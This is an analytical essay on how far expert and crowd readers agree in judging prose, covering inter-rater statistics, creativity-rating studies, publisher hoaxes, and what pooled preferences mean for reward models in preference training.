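# Expert and Crowd Judgments of Good Prose: How Far They Differ and What That Means for Preference Training

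## What is being measured when people judge prose?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind test that paired human passages with passages on the same content that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had produced from a prompt. Writers from American graduate writing programmes preferred the human passages, while general readers with college degrees, who saw the same pairs, leaned towards the AI prose.

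Psychologists have studied who can judge creative work, and how well the judges agree, since at least 1918. AI companies now adjust language models to produce more of what people choose, so it matters whose choices they collect. A split like the one in the 2025 test may reflect a difference of taste, but it may also come from the wording of the question, from who happened to be in each group, or from readers who would have answered differently on another day.

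### The question put to the reader

There is no outside criterion for judging prose. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which introduces a collection of 317 million preference judgments, uses the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's definition of a creative domain as one in which people in the field, such as editors, juries and voters, decide what a product is worth. What a study measures therefore depends heavily on how it words the question to its judges. Researchers have asked whether a text is good, whether it is creative, whether it is literary, and which of two texts the reader prefers.

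Readers rate the same book differently depending on whether they are asked how good it is or how literary it is. *The Riddle of Literary Quality* (van Dalen-Oskam, 2023) reports on a 2013 Dutch online survey, completed by 13,784 people, who rated novels from a list of 401 on a seven-point scale for each question. The organisers left "literary" undefined because they wanted to find out what readers meant by it. Sophie Kinsella's romance *I've Got Your Number* averaged 5.5 for general quality and 2.4 for literary quality, and Lee Child's thriller *61 Hours* averaged 5.9 and 3.2. Every romance and suspense novel on the list scored higher for general quality than for literary quality. *Fifty Shades of Grey* came last on both scales, with 3.5 and 2.1. A survey that asked only how good the books were would have found much smaller differences between them than one that asked only how literary they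 were.

Psychologists usually ask judges to rate creativity, which is commonly defined as a combination of novelty and appropriateness. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) point out that this definition doesn't specify who must find the work new. An outsider may find original what a specialist has seen many times. Whether two groups agree can also depend on which quality they are asked to rate. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) describe a 1996 experiment by Hekkert and van Wieringen in which experts and interested non-experts scored student art. The two groups' scores correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality.

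Preference is also different from perceived quality, since a reader can prefer one book for the train and still think another is better written. Researchers also use the word loosely. Chakrabarty and colleagues use "prefer" in their paper's title, but they asked which passage was better written overall and, as a separate task, which came closer to a given author's style. So if experts rate how creative some stories are and lay readers rate how much they enjoyed them, a low correlation between the two sets of scores is little evidence that their tastes differ, because the groups may have answered different questions.

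### Raters and tasks

An expert reader is someone with professional standing in writing or judging literature, such as a published author, editor, critic or graduate of a writing programme. A lay reader has no such standing. Crowd raters are lay readers whom researchers recruit in large numbers, usually online, to rate or compare texts, either for pay or by voting. A quasi-expert, such as an English teacher, has more experience than a lay reader but no recognised standing.

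The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Kaufman and Baer's example of a quasi-expert is a candidate for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in art. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe the 28 writing-programme readers in the 2025 test as MFA candidates, so by that standard they would be quasi-experts, although several have since taken editorial posts at literary magazines or signed with major publishers. Expertise is also narrow. Kaufman and Baer argue that a Pulitzer jury may be a poor choice for judging the poems of ten-year-olds, and a specialist in haiku a poor choice for judging sonnets.

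Lay readers vary at least as much. The fiction readers in the Dutch survey read an average of 28.5 books a year, and more than 70 per cent of the respondents had higher vocational or university education. The lay raters in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were 106 undergraduates who took part for course credit. Neither group is a representative sample of the public, and a result from one may not hold for the other.

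Studies also differ in how they record judgments. Much of the research on creativity uses the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges work alone, without a rubric, and researchers use their average rating as the measure. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, had 13 judges sort school pupils' writing into low, medium and high piles and then split the piles into six levels. They also reprint the instructions from an earlier experiment, which told judges that "what creativity means to you can remain a mystery". As *Expertise, Domains, and the CAT* (2024) explains, judges compare the works with one another and apply no absolute standard, so a 5 in a batch of school poems can't be compared with a 5 in a batch of magazine poems.

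With a rubric, the designer decides which qualities count, and the rater reports only how far the text has them. With pairwise preference, the rater must choose the better of two texts, so there is no scale and raters don't have to agree on what a 4 means. But the choice doesn't show how much better the rater thought one text was. A reader who finds two passages equally dull must still pick one, and that choice is recorded the same way as a strong preference.

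*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) brings together five collections of ratings that differ in most of these respects.

| Texts | Raters | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses, half by people and half by a fine-tuned BART-large, a small language model | 68 business students | 7-point scales for five qualities, among them creativity and readability |
| 1,056 short narratives, 960 of them by AI | 10 crowd raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk | 5-point scales |
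| 65 short stories from one prompt, 60 of them by 12 language models | 10 literature students | 10-point scales for ten qualities |
| 48 short stories: 12 from *The New Yorker*, 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 14 yes-or-no questions |
| 180 film synopses: 60 by the novelist Patricio Pron, 120 by GPT-4 | 6 editors, scholars and writing instructors | 7-point scales under a rubric |

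To compare ratings, Marco and colleagues added up each reader's marks for each text, then rescaled that reader's totals so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. This removes differences in how harshly readers mark, but not differences between the questions. A score of 1 means only that the reader gave no other text in the batch a higher total.

### Measures of agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the consistency with which different raters order the same texts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually report kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

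kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In the 2025 test, kappa for writing quality was 0.08 among lay readers and 0.41 among expert readers. If raters split their choices evenly between two categories, chance agreement is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.08 corresponds to raw agreement of 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 54 per cent, and 0.41 to about 70 per cent. If they put three quarters of their choices into one category, chance agreement rises to 0.625, and a kappa of 0.41 corresponds to raw agreement of about 78 per cent.

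A kappa of 0.08 among lay readers is compatible with a shared preference. If the same share of readers, q, favours the more popular text in every pair, and chance agreement is 50%, kappa equals (2q − 1)². The lay readers' 0.08 then implies a split of roughly 64 to 36, and the experts' 0.41 a split of 82 to 18. Nineteen lay readers and three expert readers judged each pair. On the same assumptions, a majority of the nineteen would choose the text that lay readers in general favour about nine times in ten, and a majority of the three would match the wider expert preference about as often. The two panels may therefore have been about equally consistent, even though individual lay readers were hard to predict.

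For ratings on a scale, researchers more often use a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is unaffected by how harshly a group rates overall. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, ten published poets and the 106 students rated short science-fiction poems for creativity. The poets' average was 3.09 and the students' was 4.47, but the correlation between the two groups' averages for each poem would be the same if every student had marked a point lower. This is useful here because the students' scores may not be on the scale the article describes. The article gives their highest average for a single poem as 6.88, on a scale that stopped at 6.

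Coefficient alpha treats a panel of raters like the items of an exam and estimates how reliable their average is. It rises with the number of raters even if no individual gets any better, because their errors cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula describes the rise. If r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters, then

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 106 students reached an alpha of .935, higher than the ten poets' .832. Run backwards, the formula gives a reliability of about .12 for one student and .33 for one poet. Run forwards again for ten students, it gives .575, the figure that Kaufman and colleagues report. It would take about 37 students to match the ten poets. (The article also lists an adjusted alpha of .804 for the poets, which is hard to explain, since there were ten of them to begin with.)

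Alpha means little without the size of the panel. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 13 judges of school writing reached an alpha of .868 for poems. As a more cautious check, the researchers drew three pairs of judges at random, whose ratings correlated at .66 on average. But an alpha of .868 from 13 judges implies an average correlation between pairs of only about .34, so the three pairs probably happened to agree more than most. Baer and colleagues then graded their correlations with bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which label .61 to .80 "substantial" agreement. Landis and Koch made those bands for categorical data, and a kappa and a correlation of the same size don't represent the same amount of agreement.

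None of these measures shows that a panel is right. High reliability means that the raters shared some standard, but Kaufman and colleagues caution that it may be the wrong one.

### Noise, private taste and group differences

It helps to think of one reader's rating of one text as a sum:

rating = what all readers respond to + what the reader's group responds to + private taste + noise

Noise is whatever would change if the same person judged the same text again. Some of it comes from careless reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read when they compare AI responses and found that they tend to skip the later part, although those who read less did not disagree with others more. Private taste is stable but belongs to one person. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues built *LiteraryTaste* (2025), a dataset for tailoring creative writing to individual readers, which only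 makes sense if such taste exists. The group term covers what one set of readers systematically values and another does not, and it is the only one of the three that is a disagreement between groups.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which is unwanted variation that hides the true label, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. This division is too coarse for comparing experts with lay readers, because it counts both individual taste and group differences as signal.

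Researchers have to ask the same person to judge the same thing twice to separate noise from private taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters who judged how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but only 0.37 with one another, so a good part of the disagreement was stable and personal. For judgments of gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room for private taste. The 2025 test found a kappa of 0.08 among lay readers but did not include this check. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, which is plausible. They also asked for written reasons and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but a pair could run to 900 words, too many to read in that time, so some of the disagreement may reflect skimming.

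The group term is easier to separate from the other two. Private taste and noise differ from reader to reader, so they shrink in the average of a large panel, while a group's shared standard stays. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, individual people's ratings of the beauty of images correlated with one another at only about 0.40, but the averages of two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.976. If expert and lay readers differed only through noise and private taste, the averages of a large enough expert panel and a large enough lay panel would have to agree closely.

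When two groups share one standard, the correlation between their average ratings should be about the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities. For the poets and the students that is √(.832 × .935), or about .88, but Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of .22. Noise and private taste cannot explain a gap that large, so the two groups must have used different standards, at least for those poems. This does not prove that expertise caused the difference, because the groups also differed in age and motivation. The poets were volunteers from an alumni site for a poetry workshop, and the students were 21 on average and took part for credit.

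Marco and colleagues describe each reader by a set of weights on measurable features of a text, such as sentence length or variation in sentiment, and then look for readers with similar weights. On this view, two groups disagree when their weights differ systematically, and the average weights of a mixed crowd may not match those of any actual reader.

### How judgments train a language model

Preference training uses such judgments to change a language model. People read two or more outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any text in a way that predicts what the raters would have picked. In *LitBench*, for example, Fein, Russo and colleagues assembled 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit to train reward models for fiction. Developers then have the language model write many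 texts, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model in small steps so that high-scoring writing becomes more likely. People read almost none of these texts. The reward model learns from people's choices, usually without the reasons behind them. Unless the developers record who made each choice, it fits the choices of poets, students and people who didn't finish reading as though one reader had made them all.

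## Do expert readers agree with one another?

A reward model trained on experts' choices would learn one standard only if the experts shared one. Two findings on expert agreement appear to conflict but reflect roughly the same amount of it. In one well-known study, well-qualified readers gave grades spanning almost the whole scale, while other researchers report panels with a reliability above .90.

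### Poems without names

In *Practical Criticism*, Richards (1929) describes an experiment he ran for some years as a lecturer at Cambridge and elsewhere. He gave his audience four printed poems at a time, without the poets' names, and asked them to comment freely. The poems ranged from Shakespeare to the popular American versifier Ella Wheeler Wilcox. Readers had a week to comment anonymously, and they usually read each poem at least four times. Richards used thirteen poems and about four hundred students in all. Bredin, in *I. A. Richards and the Philosophy of Practical Criticism*, quotes an account that calls the result "horrifying". In that account, magazine poets drew extravagant praise, while Donne, Hopkins and Christina Rossetti did badly.

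*Practical Criticism* is weaker evidence about experts than its fame suggests, because most of the readers it studied were undergraduates working towards an English degree. Richards doubted that more discerning readers could easily be found elsewhere. He guessed, but never tested, that members of the Royal Society of Literature would write more uniform comments, or at least comments more uniform in style, though they would still surprise him on equally essential matters.

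He also thought that readers' fundamental difficulty was working out what a poem meant, followed by private memories, stock responses and fixed ideas about technique. When two readers disagree because one has misread the poem, their tastes may not differ. Professional readers presumably misread less often than students do.

### Fifty-three graders

For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton of the Educational Testing Service had 53 "distinguished readers" grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They could use nine grades and had no common instructions on what to reward, because the researchers wanted to see how people grade when left to their own standards. Of the 300 papers, 94 per cent received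 at least seven different grades, and no paper received fewer than five different grades. The median correlation between two readers was .31.

The correlation between readers is more informative than the spread of their grades, though people often cite the spread. Fifty-three readers will cover much of a nine-point scale even when they agree fairly well. Suppose each reader's grades have a standard deviation of two points. With a correlation of .31, the highest and lowest of 53 grades for one paper would typically be about seven and a half points apart, nearly the whole scale. With a correlation of .70, they would still be about five points apart, so a typical paper would receive about six different grades.

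Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or individual readers' preferences. The rest included substantial agreement on general merit. To explain the remaining systematic differences, they used factor analysis, which groups readers whose grades rise and fall together, and found five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Two competent readers could therefore disagree consistently because one cared most about the argument and the other about the phrasing.

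The schools probably didn't just reflect the readers' professions. On average, readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. This was also true of the writers and editors, the only people in the study who count as expert readers in the sense used here, so they didn't agree unusually closely among themselves. English teachers grade for a living and may do it with less random error, which would raise their correlation with everybody.

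It is less clear how well the evidence supports the five schools. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) applied a similar method to 20 readers of 38 essays. They found one large general factor, which indicates considerable agreement, and three weak clusters that they thought might be due to chance. The 1961 study used far more readers and papers, so its clusters deserve more trust. Later scholars of writing assessment, including Haswell, criticised it for reducing judgment to a handful of factors. Haswell now thinks this criticism was partly unfair to Diederich, who built a scale from those factors to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling their differences.

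### Panels of judges

Psychologists who use the consensual assessment technique usually report much higher agreement. Amabile required judges to have experience in the domain, work alone, receive no training, and see the works in different random orders. The first time researchers used a task, she also wanted judges to rate other qualities, such as technical execution, to check that the creativity ratings were distinct from them. Baer and colleagues report that panels working this way typically reach a coefficient alpha above .70, which researchers treat as the minimum, and often reach .90 or more.

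But alpha rises with the size of the panel. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, note that Amabile's own panels in 1982 had between three and 21 judges. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the average correlation between two judges that each panel needs in order to reach a given alpha:

| Judges on the panel | Correlation needed for an alpha of .70 | Correlation needed for an alpha of .90 |
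|---|---|---|
| 3 | .44 | .75 |
| 5 | .32 | .64 |
| 10 | .19 | .47 |
| 21 | .10 | .30 |

A panel of 21 can meet the usual minimum for reliability even if its members barely agree. By the same formula, six of Diederich's readers, correlating at .31, would have met that minimum, and ten would have reached a reliability of about .82. The ten published poets in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment reached .832. So Diederich and colleagues were disturbed by almost exactly the same level of agreement that Kaufman and colleagues considered good. The figures differ because Diederich's team reported the correlation between individual readers, while Kaufman's team reported the reliability of the panel's average.

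Cseh and Jeffries warn that a panel of more than ten judges probably raises the risk of a false positive, meaning a finding of consensus where there is little. The warning is right about agreement between individual judges but slightly too strong for panel averages. The average of 21 judges is more stable than the average of three, so a researcher who only needs a stable ranking of poems can rely on it. But a high alpha does not show that any one judge could stand in for the others.

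More broadly, they complain that studies using the technique differ too much to support a single figure for expert agreement. The number of judges has ranged from two to 134, and the rating scales from three points to ten. In one study each judge seems to have made more than 3,500 ratings, and fatigue probably made their ratings less reliable. Some researchers trained their judges beforehand, which goes against Amabile's rules and could raise agreement.

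The choice of expert matters as well. Kaufman and colleagues describe an early study by Amabile in which artists' and art teachers' ratings of 22 children's collages correlated at .65. Judges within each group were consistent enough that the correlation should have been about .80 or higher if the two groups fully shared a standard. With only 22 collages, the shortfall could be due to chance, but it is consistent with Diederich's study, in which well-qualified readers valued different things.

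### Editors and famous manuscripts

Editors make these judgments with money at stake, and writers have long tried to expose their mistakes. Futility Closet's *The Steps Experiment* (2007) reprints an 1888 magazine item about an author who copied out Milton's *Samson Agonistes*, renamed it *Like a Giant Refreshed*, and sent it to publishers and editors, who declined it.

Time's *Polish Joke* describes the best-known modern case. In 1975 Chuck Ross, a freelance writer in Los Angeles, sent four publishers 21 pages of *Steps*, the Jerzy Kosinski novel that had won the National Book Award in 1969. All four rejected it. In 1977 he typed out the whole book and sent it under the name Erik Demos to 14 publishers and 13 literary agents. None of them recognised it or wanted it. Random House, which had published the novel, replied with a form letter.

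Some of the other replies show that somebody had read the manuscript. Houghton Mifflin, which published three of Kosinski's books, admired the style and mentioned Kosinski as a comparison, but objected that the novel didn't add up to a satisfactory whole. One agent found it too fragmented and dreamlike to sell well, a forecast that may reveal little about the prose. Other replies contain no judgment of the book. One agent had no time to read unsolicited fiction, and another had no record of receiving the manuscript.

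The British test of 2006 has the same weakness. Calvert and Iredale (2006), in *Publishers toss Booker winners into the reject pile*, sent the opening chapters of two Booker Prize winners of the 1970s, V. S. Naipaul's *In a Free State* and Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*, to 20 publishers and agents. They received 21 replies, all rejections except one from the agent Barbara Levy, who asked to see more of the Middleton. Two chapters to 20 recipients make 40 submissions, so nearly half got no answer. A companion article in The Sunday Times accounts for 16 replies about Middleton, which leaves only about five for Naipaul, though the rejection of his chapter caused most of the astonishment.

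Hensher (2006), in *Don't blame publishers for failing to pick the best*, argues that in most cases the only reader was probably a badly paid recent graduate who expected to find nothing good in a pile of unsolicited manuscripts. He wasn't surprised that agents found Middleton's style old-fashioned, but the failure to recognise Naipaul astonished him. The odds of acceptance were poor in any case. Carole Blake, one of the agents, told The Sunday Times that she received up to 50 novels a day and took on six new authors a year. At 50 novels each working day, she would take on about one in 2,000. Even if a book had a one-in-20 chance at each office, a hundred times better than that, all 20 offices would reject it more than a third of the time.

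The hoaxes show that a famous text can lose most of its standing when it arrives without its author's name. Richards had expected editors to be the first to admit how hard it is to judge verse without a hint of where it came from. But the hoaxes provide almost no evidence that editors disagree with one another. The recipients of *Steps* all rejected it, so they disagreed only with the prize jury. The hoaxers also did not send out ordinary or bad manuscripts for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the same readers would have ranked Naipaul above the other submissions that arrived that day.

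Genuine rejections are a little more informative. In The Booker Prizes' *The Booker Prize nominated books that were rejected by publishers*, Douglas Stuart's agents confirm that 32 American and 12 British publishers turned down *Shuggie Bain*, which went on to win the prize. Agents had submitted the book, so it had a better chance of a serious reading, and at least one publisher disagreed with the 44. But people tell this story because the book won, and nobody keeps a list of the novels that 44 publishers refused and later readers would have refused too. A proper test would have several professionals read the same batch of weak and strong texts without seeing the writers' names.

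### Fourteen questions about 48 stories

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) came close to such a test. They recruited ten experts: two lecturers and two professors of creative writing, two literary agents, and four writers with an MFA. (Marco and colleagues count seven raters for the same collection.) GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a counterpart to each of the 12 *New Yorker* stories, using a one-sentence plot summary and aiming for about the same length. Three experts each read a *New Yorker* story and its three AI counterparts, shuffled and unsigned. They answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story and gave a written reason for every answer.

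The questions came from eight other people with a background in creative writing, who proposed 126 measures. Many of these overlapped, which suggests that experts largely agree on what to look for. The researchers sorted the measures into 14 groups, one for each question. Five questions cover what the researchers call fluency, including whether the ending feels earned. Flexibility, originality and elaboration have three questions each, including whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a subtext.

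They agreed less on whether a given story had it. Fleiss' kappa for the separate questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 and averaged 0.41, about the same as among the expert readers in the 2025 test. The experts answered "yes" a little under 40 per cent of the time, so a kappa of 0.41 means that two of them gave the same answer in roughly 72 per cent of cases, compared with about 53 per cent expected by chance. On the question with the lowest kappa, two experts would give the same answer in about 65 per cent of cases.

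When Chakrabarty and colleagues counted how many of the 14 tests each story passed, the experts' totals correlated at .69, more than twice the figure for Diederich's readers. This is partly because adding up 14 answers cancels random error, much as adding raters does. The experts may also have formed one overall impression of a story and let it influence all their answers, in which case they agreed on the impression and not on the details. Nobody had told them that any of the stories came from AI, but when asked afterwards, they attributed more than 80 per cent of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI. If they suspected this while scoring and marked those stories down for it, their totals would agree more even if they judged the craft differently.

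### Bad from good, and good from excellent

Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. If each judge's rating is the text's quality plus an error, the expected correlation between two judges is

correlation = variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance of the error)

Judges' scores correlate less when the texts are closer in quality, even if the judges' errors stay the same size. Ratings from the 13 judges of school writing, five of them writers or editors, had alphas of .940 for stories and .957 for personal narratives. Baer and colleagues attribute these unusually high figures to the unusually wide range of creativity in a national sample of 13- and 14-year-olds. An alpha of .940 from 13 judges implies an average correlation of about .55 between pairs of judges. If the stories had varied half as much in quality and the judges had made errors of the same size, that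 correlation would have been about .23.

The effect on pairwise choices is just as large. On the same assumptions, one of these judges would pick the better of two stories about 94 per cent of the time if the stories were two standard deviations apart in quality, but only about 65 per cent of the time if they were half a standard deviation apart. This is why experts can separate bad writing from good far more reliably than good from excellent. The calculation may overstate their reliability among excellent texts, because it assumes that personal taste matters no more there than among poor ones. Genre may also matter. The same 13 judges' ratings correlated at only about .34 on poems from the same national sample, either because the poems varied less in quality or because poetry is harder to agree about.

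The stories in *Art or Artifice?* differed widely in their scores. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, those by GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 around 30 per cent, and those by GPT-3.5 about 9 per cent. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89 per cent of cases (32 of 36). With gaps this wide, they could have reached the correlation of .69 without agreeing on the order of stories from the same source, if the totals for those stories had a standard deviation of about 2.6 tests. The rankings don't show whether they agreed on that order, because each group of four contained exactly one professional story, so no expert had to rank one *New Yorker* story against another.

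## How closely do lay ratings match expert ratings of the same texts?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which students and professional writers rated the same texts for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .71 for short stories but only .22 for poems. Adding many more students would barely have raised either correlation, so most of the disagreement reflects a difference between the groups.

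### Poems and stories by the same students

The poems and stories came from 205 American college students, who wrote online for extra credit and had ten minutes for each text. For the 2008 poetry experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, they wrote a "SciFaiku", a haiku-like poem of fewer than 17 syllables about science fiction. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) describes the second experiment, for which they wrote a story called either "2305" or "Execution". Two of the stories were blank, which left 203.

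Ten published poets rated the poems, and ten published writers rated the stories. Five of the writers had an MFA in creative writing, three others had a PhD in English, and all ten had experience of reading student work. The lay raters were 106 students at a Californian university. Both articles report the same average age and the same numbers of men and women for the lay panel, so the same students probably rated both the poems and the stories. If so, a difference between lay raters can't explain why lay and expert ratings matched so much better for stories, but a difference between the expert panels might. Kaufman and colleagues assumed that the poets usually read much better poems than these, whereas the writers were used to student work.

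| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient alpha, ten experts | .832 | .924 |
| Coefficient alpha, 106 students | .935 | .925 |
| Coefficient alpha, adjusted to ten students | .575 | .533 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | .216 | .709 |

Raters were told to ignore spelling and punctuation in the stories, so the results are only indirect evidence of how they judge prose. A clumsily written story with a clever idea could score well with both groups.

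### What a larger student panel would change

By the Spearman–Brown calculation given earlier, about 37 students are as reliable as ten poets in rating the poems. For the stories, the formula gives a reliability of about .55 for one writer and .10 for one student, so about 105 students are needed to match ten writers, almost exactly the number Kaufman and colleagues had.

Matching the experts' reliability is not the same as matching their ratings. To correct for noise and private taste, divide the observed correlation by the one expected if the two groups shared a standard:

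poems: .216 / √(.832 × .935) = .216 / .882 ≈ .25

stories: .709 / √(.924 × .925) = .709 / .924 ≈ .77

The results are estimates of how closely the groups would agree if each panel were unlimited in size. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of .25 means that the two unlimited panels would disagree about which of two poems was more creative in about 42 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For stories, they would disagree in about 22 per cent.

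The same arithmetic, run forwards, shows what each extra student buys:

| Students on the panel | Correlation with the ten poets | Correlation with the ten writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .08 | .24 |
| 10 | .17 | .54 |
| 106 (observed) | .22 | .71 |
| Unlimited | .22 | .74 |

The average rating from 37 students would be as reliable as the average from ten poets, but the two averages would correlate at only about .20. The averages from two panels of ten similar poets would correlate at about .83. Adding students beyond the first hundred or so makes the lay average more stable but doesn't bring it noticeably closer to the experts' average.

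A later reanalysis of the story ratings provides a check on one of these predictions. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) drew 100 random groups of ten students and correlated each group's average with that of the writers. The mean correlation was .56, close to the .54 predicted in the table. For all the students together, it was .72 (.709 in the original study). Kaufman and colleagues treat this drop as a further reason to avoid lay raters. It is a good reason to avoid small lay panels, but random error and private taste account for all of it, so it adds no evidence that lay and expert standards differ.

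The individual groups of ten ranged from .22 to .76. A researcher who had recruited only ten students could therefore have reported that lay and expert readers barely agree about stories, or that they agree quite well, depending on who turned up. (The reanalysis also gives an alpha of .99 for all the students together, which must be a mistake or a different calculation. An alpha of .99 from 106 raters would imply about .90 for ten of them, and the random groups averaged .53.)

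### Were the students more generous?

Kaufman and colleagues also concluded that the poets probably had higher standards than the students, because the poets' ratings averaged 3.09 and the students' averaged 4.47. This is doubtful because the printed instructions asked raters to place roughly equal numbers of poems at each of six levels. Anyone who did so would have averaged about 3.5, however good they thought the poems were.

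The students can't all have used a six-point scale, because one poem averaged 6.88 and their marks also vary too much. The published figures imply that a typical student's marks had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With an average of 4.47, the most a six-point scale allows is 2.3, even if the students gave only ones and sixes. They may have used a ten-point scale, which the instructions for the stories specify. On that scale, 4.47 is 39 per cent of the way from the lowest mark to the highest, while the poets' 3.09 is 42 per cent of the way up theirs. On that assumption, the students were slightly harsher than the poets. None of this affects the correlation between the groups.

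The students and the writers gave the stories similar marks overall, averaging 4.79 and 4.50. But the stories' average marks varied much less among the students, with a standard deviation of 0.73 compared with 1.85 for the writers. Individual students spread their marks almost as widely as individual writers did, with standard deviations of about 2.2 and 2.4, but they disagreed so much about which stories deserved high marks that their averages bunched around the middle of the scale. The narrow spread of those averages therefore doesn't mean that most students found the stories much alike.

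### Readers between the two groups

The 2013 study also had 41 quasi-experts rate the same stories. They formed four groups, and Kaufman and colleagues correlated each group's average with that of the ten writers:

| Raters | Number | Correlation with the ten writers |
|---|---|---|
| Students active in creativity research | 12 | .91 |
| Working English teachers | 9 | .86 |
| Trainee primary school teachers | 10 | .80 |
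| Trainee English teachers | 10 | .77 |
| All quasi-experts | 41 | .89 |
| Random groups of ten lay students | 10 | .56 on average |
| All lay students | 106 | .72 |

The lowest figure for a quasi-expert group, .77, is higher than the highest among the 100 random groups of lay students. Corrected for noise, the correlation between all the quasi-experts and the writers is about .94, which suggests that the two groups apply nearly the same standards. Kaufman and Baer had suggested a year earlier that quasi-experts might be a workable compromise between professionals and novices, and the results for these stories support that.

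Knowledge of literature does not seem to explain the order of the groups. If it did, the trainee English teachers should have come closer to the professional writers than the trainee primary school teachers, and both should have come closer than the students of creativity research, who had no particular background in fiction. Panels of nine to twelve people are too small to rank the groups with much confidence, but the result suggests that some of the gap comes from how people understand the question. A student rating 203 stories for course credit might confuse a creative story with an enjoyable one, while someone who has spent a year or two on creativity research is unlikely to.

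Readers who write seriously also give ratings close to the experts', even when they are young. For *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?*, Kaufman, Gentile and Baer (2005) recruited eight high-school students from a selective summer arts programme in New Jersey that took one in ten applicants for creative writing. The students and 13 adults rated 28 poems and 27 stories by 13- and 14-year-olds. The adults were four published writers, four teachers and five psychologists who study creativity. The students' average ratings correlated with the adults' at .78 for poems and .77 for stories, and with those of the four writers alone at .80 and .74.

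Eight students reached an alpha of .82 on the poems, almost as high as ten published poets reached in 2008. Correcting for noise raises the correlations with the adults to about .92 for poems and .95 for stories. These estimates are rough because there were few texts. With 28 poems, an observed correlation of .78 is compatible with anything from about .57 to .89.

### Does familiarity narrow the gap?

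Kaufman and colleagues suggested that students matched the experts better on stories than on poems because most people read some fiction and few read poetry. If so, lay readers should stand in for experts better on forms that more people read. The gifted students, who wrote creatively themselves, fit this explanation because they agreed with the adults as closely on poems as on stories.

Some evidence also suggests that experience changes how people read a poem. In *Reading Russian poetry*, Fokin, Blohm and Riekhakaynen (2022) tracked the eye movements of ten professional poets and ten people who read poetry less than once a month as they read four Russian poems of 16 or 17 lines. The infrequent readers sped up as they went through a poem. On their first pass, they also spent an average of 293 milliseconds on the last word of a line, against 323 on other words. The poets kept a steady pace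 and spent 269 milliseconds on words in either position. The end of a line is often important in a poem, so the infrequent readers may have been missing something. But Fokin and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the poems and didn't test prose for comparison, and the two groups did equally well at filling in missing words.

Other results fit the familiarity account less well. Ten students agreed with one another less about stories (.533) than about poems (.575). If they had judged stories with more understanding, one would expect them to agree more about stories. The experts, by contrast, were more consistent about stories.

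Film is harder to fit to this explanation, since students watch plenty of films. In the 2013 article, Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of film ratings by critics, IMDb users, and college students without special experience of film. Critics' and students' ratings correlated at .43, well below the .71 for stories. This suggests that exposure alone isn't enough to produce close agreement. It doesn't refute the explanation, because released films probably vary less in quality than ten-minute student stories, which would lower the correlation.

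A simpler explanation is that the stories gave readers more text to judge. They averaged 194 words and ranged from 22 to 1,893 (Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022, *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*). A reader needs no training to see that one student has written a story and another has given up after two sentences. Such differences in effort hardly show in a poem of fewer than 17 syllables.

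Johnson and colleagues also found that every group, from the professional writers to the lay students, tended to give higher ratings to stories whose words were further apart in meaning. They measured this distance with BERT, an early language model from Google, and treated it as a sign that a story connected remote ideas. It correlated at between .45 and .50 with each group's ratings. This shared preference could account for about a third of the correlation between the professional writers' ratings and the students'.

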